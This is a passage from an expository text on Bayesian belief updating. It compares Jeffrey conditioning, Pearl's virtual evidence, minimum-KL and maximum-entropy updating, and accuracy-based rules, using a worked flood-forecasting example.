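The formula takes the partition as given, and the same forecast can give different answers on different partitions. Suppose the program distinguishes two sorts of heavy rain: a thunderstorm, with probability 0.2 and a 0.45 chance of flooding, and a steady downpour, with probability 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of flooding. Together they give the old values P(R) = 0.3 and P(F given R) = 0.6. If the meteorologist has seen a front that would bring steady rain, the forecast of 0.5 might consist of 0.2 for a thunderstorm and 0.3 for a downpour. Jeffrey's formula on this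 finer partition gives P(F) = 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.41. On the partition of R and not-R it gives 0.35, because it keeps a thunderstorm twice as likely as a downpour.

Sometimes symmetry shows which partition is suitable. Diaconis and Zabell consider a doctor who is about to see three trials of a new operation and hears that another hospital has had 80 successes in 100. The three trials have eight possible outcomes, and the news is evidence about the number of successes but not their order. If the doctor used to regard all orders of a given number of successes as equally likely, it is reasonable to keep doing so. The doctor then only has to give new probabilities for zero, one, two and three successes, and the formula determines the probabilities of the eight outcomes.

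Yablo gives an example in which the way you learn something determines the partition. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, so the probability of two heads is 1/4. You then learn that at least one coin landed heads. If you read this on a sign, the probability of two heads rises to 1/3, as in ordinary conditioning. If instead you see one of the coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2, since the other coin is still a fair toss. Yablo accepts that you could get this answer by conditioning on a full description of how you learned the news, but prefers a rule that works directly with the different ways the proposition might be true. Jeffrey's formula can also give this result if the partition separates "both", "only Al's", "only Betty's" and "neither", and you assign them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

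Jeffrey conditioning can express almost any change in probabilities. Diaconis and Zabell show that if two distributions rule out the same worlds, there is always a partition on which one is a Jeffrey update of the other. The coarsest such partition groups worlds whose probabilities changed by the same factor. For example, the builder who trusted the flood records raised P(R) to 0.5 but kept P(F) at 0.25 and P(F given not-R) at 0.1. This change violates rigidity on R and not-R, but satisfies it on the partition "rain and flood", "rain without flood" and "no rain". Without knowing the partition, we can therefore infer almost nothing about an agent's new beliefs from the fact that it uses Jeffrey conditioning.

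### Can later evidence undermine the input?

Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that the meteorologist was reading yesterday's charts (M), independent of whether heavy rain is coming (R). The builder imposes P(R) = 0.5 and later learns that M is true. The forecast was worthless, so P(R) should return to 0.3.

It does not, because rigidity keeps the probability of M at 0.1 given R and at 0.1 given not-R. M and R are therefore still independent after the update, so learning M leaves P(R) at 0.5. Weisberg argued in 2009 that this makes both ordinary and Jeffrey conditioning "inherently anti-holistic". Whether an experience supports a belief depends on our background assumptions, and neither rule seems to let us withdraw that support when an assumption turns out to be false.

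Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the formula to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. The flood example bears this out. If the forecast moves P(R) only when the charts were current, the right new distribution is:

| | M (old charts) | not-M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| not-R | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

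Here P(R) is 0.5 overall but 0.3 given M, as it should be. The probability of M given R has dropped from 0.10 to 0.06, so the change was not rigid on R and not-R. It is a Jeffrey update on the four combinations in the table.

Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on a theory. The rule reduces to ordinary conditioning when the evidence's meaning does not. Miller holds that conditioning is only one part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem.

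Wagner's reply seems to defend the formula adequately, but it doesn't help a builder who enters only P(R) = 0.5. To get the table above, the builder must think of M in advance and supply a number for each combination. A source can be defective in many ways, and the program will ignore any that the partition leaves out.

### Conditioning in a larger space

An agent could also reach the new distribution by ordinary conditioning if it had one more proposition to condition on. Diaconis and Zabell prove that such a proposition exists exactly when, for some constant B, no world's probability rises by more than a factor of B. With finitely many worlds, this only requires that every world with prior probability 0 stays at 0. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no such B. For example, conditioning cannot turn a Poisson distribution into a geometric one, because geometric probabilities shrink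 much more slowly for large numbers, so the factor grows without limit.

Their proof shows how to build the extra proposition. In the flood example, the largest factor is 5/3, for the worlds with heavy rain. Let E be a proposition that has probability 1 if heavy rain falls and 3/7 otherwise, whether or not the river floods. Its total probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and conditioning on it gives P(R) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. E might be "the meteorologist reports one half", if the meteorologist issues that report before all heavy rain and on three sevenths of other occasions.

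The theorem doesn't show that anyone held such beliefs about E beforehand, and Suzumura had no prior probabilities for the sounds he heard on the telephone. Diaconis and Zabell say it would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process" to explain a listener's recognition of an actor's voice as conditioning on a list of vocal features. The larger space also saves no work, because conditioning on E requires the probability of "A and E" for every A of interest, which amounts to assessing all the new probabilities directly.

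The psychological point has less force for a program, which can record every message exactly, but modelling the messages is still laborious. Dietrich and colleagues add that such a model must include every type of message in advance. In their example, Ann is hiring and gives Bob even odds of being competent. She writes to ask whether he has work experience, which would raise the probability to 4/5. His reply is in poor English, which she had not considered, and before reaching his answer she lowers the probability to 1/8. Jeffrey conditioning updates her other beliefs accordingly. When she then reads that he does have experience, ordinary conditioning raises the probability to 4/11, and she turns him down. To reproduce this by ordinary conditioning alone, Ann would have needed prior probabilities for poor English, awkwardness, poetic style and any other surprise a letter might contain.

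### Virtual evidence

The proposition E affects the result only through the ratio between its probability given heavy rain and its probability otherwise, which is 1 to 3/7, or 7 to 3. Pearl's method asks the designer for this ratio alone. In a Bayesian network, the designer attaches an extra node to R, gives it probabilities in the ratio 7 to 3, and conditions on it without saying what event it stands for. Such an input is *virtual evidence*. It changes the odds of R by a simple rule:

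new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

The prior odds of heavy rain are 3 to 7, so a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 makes them even. Every other belief gets the same probability as under Jeffrey's formula. No finite ratio can raise a probability to 1, so later evidence can always reverse the change.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, notes that multiplying both likelihoods by the same number has no effect, and that equal likelihoods leave all beliefs unchanged. A builder could mistake a forecast of "one half" for a pair of likelihoods, 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the program's probability of rain would stay at 0.3.

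Jacobs shows how much the result can depend on whether a stated probability is treated as a new probability or as a likelihood. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Somebody reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is about 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. Jeffrey's formula averages these with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 12%. Pearl's method uses 0.8 and 0.2 as likelihoods, which gives 3%. The answers differ because only 6% of all results are positive, so a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 raises the probability of a positive result to only about 20%. In another of Jacobs's examples, someone is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm, and the probability of a burglary is 69% under Jeffrey's formula and 2% under Pearl's method.

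Di Lavore and colleagues trace the difference between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's to when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Jeffrey's rule rescales separately within each possible test result and then averages with the stated weights. Pearl's rule multiplies everything together and rescales once at the end, so the prior probability of each result affects its weight. The two answers can be close when a third of people are ill and the test is weak. In their example, a result that is positive with 75% certainty gives a probability of illness of 13/35, or about 37%, under Jeffrey's rule and 5/13, or about 38%, under Pearl's. A designer who checked a program only on such cases might not notice which rule it used.

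Weisberg's objection also applies to virtual evidence. A ratio attached to R alone leaves R and M independent, so learning that the charts were old still doesn't change P(R). Making the ratio depend on M fixes this. If the ratio is 7 to 3 when the charts were current and 1 to 1 when they were old, learning M returns P(R) to 0.3.

### Repeating an input

If the builder imposes P(R) = 0.5 a second time by Jeffrey's formula, nothing changes. But entering the 7:3 likelihood ratio a second time moves the odds on R from even to 7:3, which raises P(R) to 0.70 and P(F) to 0.45. A third entry raises P(R) to about 0.84.

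Each behaviour is right for some inputs. Two rain gauges with independent errors provide more evidence than one, and a program that set P(R) to 0.5 after each reading would gain nothing from the second. But if the same forecast arrives by both radio and e-mail, applying the ratio each time counts it twice. A builder who uses ratios must therefore track the source of each one.

The inputs must also concern the same thing. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (Liu, Sekatski and Scarani, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who updates a diagnosis as test results come in. This makes sense only if all the results belong to one patient. Similarly, a program that represents rain with a single proposition R would wrongly treat Tuesday's forecast as a second piece of evidence about Monday's rain.

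### The order of inputs

Suppose the river authority announces a new probability of 0.5 for a flood, in addition to the meteorologist's 0.5 for heavy rain. Under Jeffrey's rule, the result depends on which probability the program receives first, whereas likelihood ratios give the same result in either order. A ratio of 3 to 1 for F would, by itself, raise P(F) from 0.25 to 0.5.

| Inputs | P(R) | P(F) |
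|---|---|---|
| P(R) = 0.5, then P(F) = 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| P(F) = 0.5, then P(R) = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.534 |
| 7 to 3 for R and 3 to 1 for F, in either order | 0.647 | 0.618 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, the later update always produces its chosen probability and changes the one set earlier. Likelihood ratios can be applied in any order because they only multiply the weights of worlds. Both probabilities end up above 0.5 because rain and floods are evidence for each other.

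Jacobs gives a translation between the two rules, which he credits to Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, that shows why order matters. A Jeffrey input is equivalent to virtual evidence whose likelihoods are the new probabilities divided by the old ones. If the meteorologist's number comes first, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.3 to 0.5/0.7, or 7 to 3. If it comes after the flood announcement, which has already raised P(R) to 0.44, the ratio is only 14 to 11, so the program receives weaker evidence from the same words. Liu and colleagues say that soft evidence has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that Jeffrey's inputs should instead describe the strength of the evidence, so that their order would not matter, and Wagner later developed the idea using ratios between new and old odds.

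Diaconis and Zabell show that the order makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Two yes-or-no propositions must therefore be independent, unless both inputs merely repeat what the agent already believes. In one of their examples, the four equally likely suspects are a left-handed woman, a left-handed man, a right-handed woman and a right-handed man. Evidence makes it 80% probable that the thief is left-handed and then 70% probable that the thief is a woman. The probability that the left-handed woman is the thief ends up at 56% in either order, because sex and handedness were independent.

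They do not regard order dependence as "a real problem". If both orders produced all the required probabilities, and the agent judged rigidity to hold at every step of each, the results would be the same. When the results differ, the agent has a reason to reject at least one of the updates. This answer works well for a person who reconsiders rigidity before each change, but less well for a builder whose program takes in numbers automatically. Two copies of the program could receive the same messages in a different order and disagree about whether to issue a warning, and neither copy would end up with both of the announced probabilities.

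### Inputs about an effect

Another problem is that a program can lose the imposed probability of something it predicts from a fixed table. Suppose the program stores P(R) and a table that gives floods probability 0.6 with heavy rain and 0.1 without it. The builder sets P(F) to 0.5. Jeffrey's formula on F and not-F gives P(R) = 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.44. If the program stores this value and then predicts floods from its unchanged table, it gets 0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.32 instead of the imposed 0.5.

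In the full distribution, P(F) is 0.5, but P(F given R) has risen to about 0.82, because rigidity holds fixed the probabilities conditional on F and on not-F, but not those conditional on R. The program cannot keep both the table and the number. Jacobs argues more generally that one can describe a Jeffrey input by its effect on the agent's predictions only when the table contains no uncertainty.

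With a fixed table, repeating the Jeffrey input does change the result. Entering P(F) = 0.5 again moves P(R) from 0.44 to 0.54, and with further repeats P(R) approaches 0.8, the value at which the table predicts floods with probability 0.5. Repeating the input makes sense if the 0.5 is a frequency. Suppose half of many similar valleys flooded, the builder trusts the table, and nobody recorded the rain. The program can then estimate that it rained heavily in about 80% of them. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, identify the repeated update with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure, and use this to give a short proof that no step increases the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies.

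Jacobs first proved this in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021). The paper also proves a matching result for Pearl's rule, that it increases the average likelihood the agent's beliefs give to the evidence. In the flood example, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3 for heavy rain, that average rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Jacobs therefore describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a wrong prediction and Pearl's as improving a belief by adding evidence to it.

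### Matching the input to the intention

Jacobs admits that "correction" and "improvement" remain vague as guidance. It is more practical to ask what the person who supplied the number had already taken into account. Other writers he discusses describe Jeffrey's inputs as "all things considered" and Pearl's as "nothing else considered".

If the meteorologist has seen everything the program knows and still says one half, the builder should impose 0.5 by Jeffrey's formula. The formula also suits a system of several agents in which one is meant to adopt another's opinion on a shared variable. Jacobs reports this requirement from work on such networks. If the number describes how reliable an instrument is, the builder should use a likelihood ratio instead. A sensor that lights up on 70% of days with heavy rain and 30% of other days gives a ratio of 7 to 3, however likely heavy rain was beforehand.

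An expert's final probability is difficult to use when the expert doesn't know what the program has learned in the meantime. Suppose the program has already raised P(R) to 0.44 because of news about the river, and a meteorologist who hasn't heard the news then reports 0.5. Imposing 0.5 would discard most of the evidence from the river. The builder should ask which probability the meteorologist started from. If it was the long-run figure of 0.3, the meteorologist's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. If that evidence is also independent of the river news once we know whether heavy rain is coming, the program should raise P(R) to about 0.65.

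*Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) defines both rules in one diagrammatic notation, in which the user must state such modelling assumptions openly. The notation can show that two programs use different rules, but users can learn what a number was meant to express only from its source.

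## Meeting several constraints with minimum-KL updating

The builder of the flood program could not use Jeffrey's rule to give both heavy rain and a flood a probability of 0.5, because setting either one changed the other. Minimum-KL updating imposes both probabilities at once. Of all the distributions that satisfy them, it picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the program's old beliefs. Diaconis and Zabell call methods of this kind "mechanical updating", because a calculation replaces introspection about what one now believes. Such methods are therefore a natural choice for a program, though the builder still has to choose which distribution to measure the change from and how to measure it.

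### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a new distribution Q from a reference distribution P is

KL(Q, P) = the sum, over all worlds w, of Q(w) × ln(Q(w) / P(w)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and worlds with Q(w) = 0 add nothing. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a world that P rules out. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping Q and P usually changes the number.

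Jeffrey conditioning raises P(R) to 0.5 with the smallest divergence from the prior, 0.087. Also holding P(F) at 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.128, and instead keeping the probabilities of rain given a flood and given no flood fixed gives 0.285.

### One weight per constraint

Suppose the designer fixes probabilities for the propositions A1 to An. The standard way to minimise a quantity under such conditions is to attach a parameter to each of them (a Lagrange multiplier) and set the derivatives to zero. Here the derivative with respect to Q(w) gives

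ln(Q(w) / P(w)) = a constant + the sum of λi over every Ai that is true in w.

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the form of the solution:

Q(w) = P(w) × exp(the sum of λi over every Ai that is true in w) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the designer's numbers determine the λs. KL divergence is strictly convex in Q, so there is only one solution. If the constraints give probability 0 to a world that was possible before, no finite λs satisfy them, and the solution is the limit as some λs go to infinity.

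Jeffrey conditioning is the special case in which the constraints set the probabilities of the members of a partition. Each world then makes exactly one member true, so all the worlds in a member share one multiplier. The multiplier for member Ei must be qi / P(Ei) to give Ei its new probability qi, as in Jeffrey's formula.

For P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.5, the weight is about 1.43 for heavy rain and 2.45 for a flood, so a world with both gets 3.5. Dividing by Z, which is about 1.60, gives:

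| | F (flood) | not-F (no flood) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (heavy rain) | 0.393 | 0.107 | 0.500 |
| not-R | 0.107 | 0.393 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The weights act like likelihood ratios. When the program used both the 7 to 3 ratio for rain and the 3 to 1 ratio for a flood, it overshot the targets. Minimum-KL updating finds the smaller ratios, 1.43 for rain and 2.45 for a flood, that reach both targets exactly.

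Minimum-KL updating can also handle bounds. If the builder requires only that P(F) be at least 0.3, the update raises it from 0.25 to exactly 0.3, because any higher value would increase the divergence.

### Alternating Jeffrey updates

The builder can find this distribution without solving for the weights by using Jeffrey's formula to impose P(R) = 0.5, then P(F) = 0.5, then P(R) = 0.5 again, and so on. Statisticians call this *iterative proportional fitting* and use it to adjust tables of counts to known row and column totals.

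| Step | R and F | R and not-F | not-R and F | neither | P(R) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.630 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Set P(R) | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Set P(F) | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.071 | 0.346 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| Set P(R) | 0.368 | 0.132 | 0.086 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| Set P(F) | 0.406 | 0.121 | 0.094 | 0.379 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
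| Limit | 0.393 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

After five rounds, both probabilities are within 0.001 of their targets. Starting with the flood leads to the same limit, so the order of the two announcements no longer matters as long as the builder imposes them together. The method also works for longer lists of overlapping propositions, because each proposition and its negation form a two-part partition, and the program can cycle through these partitions.

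Every Jeffrey update on R or F leaves the odds ratio at 13.5, so the limit has the same ratio. When R and F each have total probability 0.5, the worlds have probabilities x, 0.5 − x, 0.5 − x and x, so x² / (0.5 − x)² = 13.5, and x is about 0.393.

The conditional probability of a flood rises from 0.6 to 0.79 given heavy rain and from 0.1 to 0.21 without it. These probabilities must change because the old values and a rain probability of 0.5 imply a flood probability of 0.35. A builder who sets both rain and flood to 0.5 has implicitly rejected the old values, and minimum-KL updating is one way to divide the correction between rainy and dry conditions. If the river authority raised its flood figure because a dam upstream is weak, the builder might prefer to put more of the correction on floods without rain.

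### When no solution exists

If at least one distribution satisfies the constraints and has a finite divergence from the prior, exactly one such distribution is closest to the prior. Diaconis and Zabell take this result from the mathematician Imre Csiszár. When the constraints are on two partitions, updating on each partition in turn, repeatedly, converges to that distribution.

The condition can fail in two ways. The constraints may contradict each other, as the hydrologist's 0.40 for "heavy rain and a flood" contradicted the river authority's 0.35 for a flood. Or they may be consistent with each other but not with the prior's zeros. Suppose the program is certain that heavy rain always brings a flood, so that "heavy rain without a flood" has probability 0. It then cannot meet both P(R) = 0.5 and P(F) = 0.35, because P(R) cannot exceed P(F). Alternating updates end up switching for ever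 between a distribution in which both probabilities are 0.5 and one in which both are 0.35. The program should therefore check that the numbers settle down, and report a conflict if they do not.

### Selecting one extension

A partial specification usually has many extensions, and Hutter and colleagues use minimum KL divergence to select one. Their formula for constructing extensions requires a weight for each combination of truth values, but the specification alone doesn't determine these weights. Their Definition 55 sets them with the exponential formula above, and they call the result "minimally more informative" than the default distribution.

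By Proposition 56, if the specification has an extension and the default gives every possible combination a positive probability, then this distribution is the unique minimum. The proof splits the divergence into a part that measures how much the probabilities of the combinations have changed and an average of the changes within each combination. The constraints concern only the first part, so the second can be made 0 by leaving every probability conditional on a combination unchanged. That leaves a problem with finitely many unknowns, even if the agent's language has infinitely many sentences.

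Suppose the coast road closes with probability 0.9 with both heavy rain and a flood, 0.2 with rain alone, 0.5 with a flood alone and 0.05 with neither. Setting P(R) and P(F) to 0.5 each raises the probability of a closure from 0.25 to 0.45. The four conditional probabilities stay the same, so the update is rigid on the combinations, though not on R and not-R. If the designer gives every specified sentence a probability of 1, only one combination remains, and the rule becomes ordinary conditioning on all the sentences together.

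Minimum-KL updating also avoids a fault of linear programming, whose short solutions make the agent certain of things nobody asserted. Hutter and colleagues point out that a proposition with positive probability under the default keeps a positive probability whenever the specification allows it. This follows from the shape of the logarithm, because giving a little probability back to a world that has lost it all always lowers the divergence at first.

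### What the change is measured from

In the earlier example, the meteorologist gives heavy rain a probability of 0.5 and the river authority gives a flood 0.35. If the program starts from its prior, imposing 0.5 for heavy rain already makes the probability of a flood 0.35, so the flood constraint has a weight of 1 and P(R and F) is 0.30. A program without a prior needs another reference distribution, usually the uniform one, which gives all four worlds 0.25. P(R and F) is then 0.175.

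| Reference | P(R and F) | P(F given R) | P(F given not-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running prior | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Uniform over four worlds | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both programs agree with both experts, but the second treats rain and floods as independent, so a report of heavy rain would not move it any closer to issuing a warning.

Minimising KL divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as maximising *entropy*, which is the sum of −Q(w) × ln Q(w) over all worlds and is largest when the probabilities are most even. In 1957, Edwin Jaynes proposed assigning probabilities this way when one has only partial information. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) notes that he meant the method for assigning probabilities against a fixed underlying measure, not for revising an arbitrary prior. Hutter and colleagues say that one can define "as uninformative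 as possible" only relative to a prior, although people often describe the maximum-entropy distribution as the one that assumes least.

With a uniform prior, the result depends on how the builder describes the worlds. Suppose the builder distinguishes flash floods from slow ones, and flash floods happen only with heavy rain. There are now five worlds, two of which contain both heavy rain and a flood. Before any constraint, the uniform probability of a flood is 3/5 instead of 1/2. After the builder imposes the experts' two numbers, P(R and F) is 0.214, and the probability of a flood given heavy rain is 0.43 instead of 0.35. These probabilities change even though the builder has only added a word to the program's vocabulary and learned nothing new about the river. With a real prior, the result stays at 0.30 however the builder splits the 0.18 for "heavy rain and a flood" between the two kinds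 of flood.

A uniform reference can also stop an agent from learning. Hutter and colleagues consider an agent that sees only black ravens. If its reference treats every combination of colours as equally likely, each raven is like a separate coin toss. However many black ravens the agent sees, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black, and it remains certain that some raven is not black. They avoid this by choosing a reference that gives general statements such as "all ravens are black" a positive probability from the start. The agent's probability for that statement then approaches 1 as it sees more black ravens, provided the reference also links the statement properly to its instances.

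A 2026 proposal would use minimum relative entropy to update an AI system's credences in rival moral views, changing them only as far as new moral evidence requires.

For the flood program, even a hydrologist's rough guess would be a better reference than a uniform distribution. The builder may not know whether a flood is six or ten times as likely with heavy rain as without it, but surely knows that it is more likely.

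### Arguments for the logarithm

When the constraints concern a single partition, the choice of distance hardly matters. Diaconis and Zabell show that Jeffrey's formula also minimises two other common measures, the Hellinger distance and the variation distance. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. The variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any proposition, and other distributions may minimise it too.

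With two partitions, the measures can select different distributions. In one of Diaconis and Zabell's examples, two propositions start out independent with probability 1/2 each, and both must rise to 2/3. The closest distribution in KL divergence gives their conjunction probability 4/9, which keeps them independent. The closest in variation distance gives it 5/12. They recommend "considerable caution" toward any claim that maximum entropy is the only correct method. In the flood example, with both probabilities at 0.5, variation distance doesn't select a single answer, because any value of P(R and F) from 0.38 to 0.43 is equally close.

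In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to settle the choice by stating conditions that any method of updating on constraints should satisfy:

- **Uniqueness.** The same prior and the same constraints lead to a single result.
- **Invariance.** A change of coordinates makes no difference. A program that measures the river in feet should reach the same beliefs as one that measures it in metres.
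- **System independence.** Suppose the program also covers a river on another continent, treats the two rivers as independent, and receives separate news about each. It should get the same result whether it updates two small distributions or one joint distribution.
- **Subset independence.** If the program receives separate news about what happens with heavy rain and what happens without it, updating the conditional probabilities in each group separately should give the same result as updating the whole distribution.

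They concluded that only minimum-KL updating, or a rule that always gives the same results, satisfies all four. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* credits them with seeing that one can state axioms for the updating method itself, without first deciding how to measure information.

Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, acknowledged that the axioms in the original proof do not imply the principle in the discrete case, which includes any program with finitely many worlds. They repaired the proof by adding the axiom that an agent should keep its prior if that prior already satisfies the new information, which is hard to dispute.

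System independence is more controversial. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that the uniqueness proofs either are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He finds that a wider class of rules, which maximise the Rényi entropies, also meets the reasonable part of the requirements. The Rényi entropies are a family with one adjustable parameter that includes ordinary entropy as a special case.

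In Diaconis and Zabell's example, the probabilities of two initially independent propositions both rise to 2/3. One member of the Rényi family selects the distribution with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which gives the conjunction 5/12. The propositions are then no longer independent, and learning that one is true would lower the other's probability from 0.67 to 0.625. On a strong reading of system independence, this is a mistake, since separate news about two things should not create a connection between them. On a weak reading, the axiom applies only if the agent *knows* that the two are independent. The agent can then add independence as a further constraint, and every rule in the family gives the conjunction 4/9.

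*Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) likewise attributes Shore and Johnson's result to the strong reading. It says that strongly correlated systems often violate this reading, and recommends a one-parameter family of entropies for them. Defenders of the logarithm reply that a single rule must work for all systems, and that this requirement excludes the alternatives.

Uffink's objection is strongest against a uniform default prior, which treats ignorance of a connection as knowledge that there is none. It is weaker when the agent has a considered prior. The flood program's prior already includes the connection between rain and floods, and minimum-KL updating preserves the strength of that connection. If the prior treats two distant rivers as independent, the builder would not want separate reports about the rivers to make them dependent.

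### Minimising expected inaccuracy instead

The axioms also presuppose something close to rigidity. When the only news is a new probability for heavy rain, subset independence requires P(F given R) and P(F given not-R) to stay the same. Someone who doubts rigidity will not accept the axiom.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start instead from the principle that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible. They measure a distribution's inaccuracy by its squared straight-line distance from the distribution that gives the actual world probability 1 and every other world 0. An agent with new constraints should adopt the distribution that has the lowest expected inaccuracy among those that satisfy them, calculated with its old probabilities. This is also the distribution, among those that satisfy the constraints, with the smallest straight-line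 distance from the old one.

Where Jeffrey's rule multiplies, theirs adds. Within each member of the partition, it adds the same amount to the probability of every world, or subtracts the same amount. If that would make a probability negative, the world gets 0, and the remaining worlds in that member absorb the difference. To raise P(R) from 0.3 to 0.5, the program adds 0.1 to each of the two worlds with heavy rain. It would have to subtract 0.1 from each of the others, but "a flood without heavy rain" has only 0.07 to lose:

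| | Prior | Jeffrey's rule | Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and F | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| R and not-F | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| not-R and F | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
| neither | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| P(F given R) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| P(F given not-R) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The additive result does better than Jeffrey's on expected inaccuracy, measured by the program's old beliefs, with a lower score of 0.593 against 0.605. But it makes the program certain that the river never floods without heavy rain, based on a forecast that rain is more likely. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule can later reverse that certainty, because adding can raise a probability from 0. They count this as an advantage over Jeffrey's rule.

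Their rule also treats imposing a probability of 1 differently from learning something for certain. Imposing P(R) = 1 gives P(F) = 0.53, whereas conditioning on R gives 0.6. They accept this difference because, in their framework, learning R rules out the worlds without heavy rain, while imposing a probability of 1 leaves them possible, so inaccuracy in those worlds still counts. A builder will find this awkward, because the program's forecast would depend on whether someone entered heavy rain as a probability of 1 or as a fact.

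Minimising expected inaccuracy gives Jeffrey's result if the designer includes rigidity among the constraints, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew do not claim to have refuted him. In their view, the two rules solve the same problem under different constraints, and accuracy alone cannot show whether to require rigidity. This is a substantial concession because it leaves that decision to the designer, who must know whether the forecast is evidence about how rain leads to floods.

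Wroński (2018) reports in *In Good Form* that Levinstein criticised their rule in 2012 and proposed a different measure of inaccuracy, −ln Q(w), where w is the actual world. This measure depends only on the probability of the actual world, and a distribution that gives that world probability 0 is infinitely inaccurate, so the program would never lower the probability of a flood without rain to 0. Wroński observes that minimising the measure's expected value is equivalent to minimising KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, KL(P, Q) instead of KL(Q, P). On a single partition, this gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule.

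Wroński's main complaint is that the squared measure depends on how finely the agent divides up the worlds. In the flood program with four worlds, raising P(R) to 0.5 lowers the probability of a flood given rain from 0.6 to 0.56. If the builder first splits "heavy rain and a flood" into equally likely flash and slow floods, three rainy worlds share the increase, two of them with a flood, and the same input raises the conditional probability to 0.63. Wroński describes two people who start with the same probabilities for rain and for who read the weather forecast, and who receive the same new numbers. They end up ranking two propositions in opposite orders, only because one of them has also considered which path the forecaster takes home. Builders often add distinctions to a program after deploying it, so this dependence is a strong practical reason to avoid the rule.

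The squared measure also behaves oddly when constraints overlap. For two propositions in four worlds, it changes the probability of the conjunction by the average of the two imposed changes, as long as no probability becomes negative. In another of Wroński's examples, rain has a probability of 0.5, the chief meteorologist was the speaker with probability 0.6, and both are true with probability 0.4. New evidence lowers the probability of rain to 0.4 and raises the probability that the chief meteorologist was speaking to 0.7. These changes average to zero, so the conjunction stays at 0.4, and the probability of "rain, but someone else was speaking" drops from 0.1 to 0. Minimum-KL updating lowers it only to 0.044.

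Wroński prefers the swapped divergence to the usual one, partly because of how it handles constraints on conditional probabilities. The two give similar results for constraints like those on the flood program. When P(R) and P(F) are both set to 0.5, the swapped version gives P(R and F) = 0.405 instead of 0.393. But it does not preserve the odds ratio, which rises from 13.5 to about 18. The program's probabilities would therefore connect rain and floods more strongly, although neither expert had commented on the connection.

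## How constraints on conditional probabilities shift other beliefs

In the earlier example, the builder set the probabilities of two individual events, P(R) and P(F), to 0.5. The builder may instead want to set a conditional probability. Suppose a hydrologist finds that silt has partly blocked the river channel and reports that heavy rain would now cause a flood with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. The builder enters P(F given R) = 0.9. Minimum-KL updating then lowers the program's probability of heavy rain from 0.30 to about 0.255, even though the hydrologist learned nothing about the weather.

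Jeffrey conditioning alone cannot apply the constraint P(flood | heavy rain) = 0.9, because it requires a new probability for every member of a partition. The relevant partition is "heavy rain and flood", "heavy rain without flood" and "no heavy rain". The constraint makes the first nine times as probable as the second but doesn't fix the probability of the third. If the probability of heavy rain, P(R), stays at 0.3, the three members get 0.27, 0.03 and 0.70. If P(R) becomes 0.5, they get 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. Both results satisfy the constraint, so P(R) has to be set in some other way, and minimum-KL updating does this by calculation.

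### The two costs

Let r be the new probability of heavy rain. The probability of a flood without heavy rain can stay at 0.1 and costs nothing, so the KL divergence from the prior has two parts:

KL = [r ln(r/0.3) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.7)] + r × D,

where D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226.

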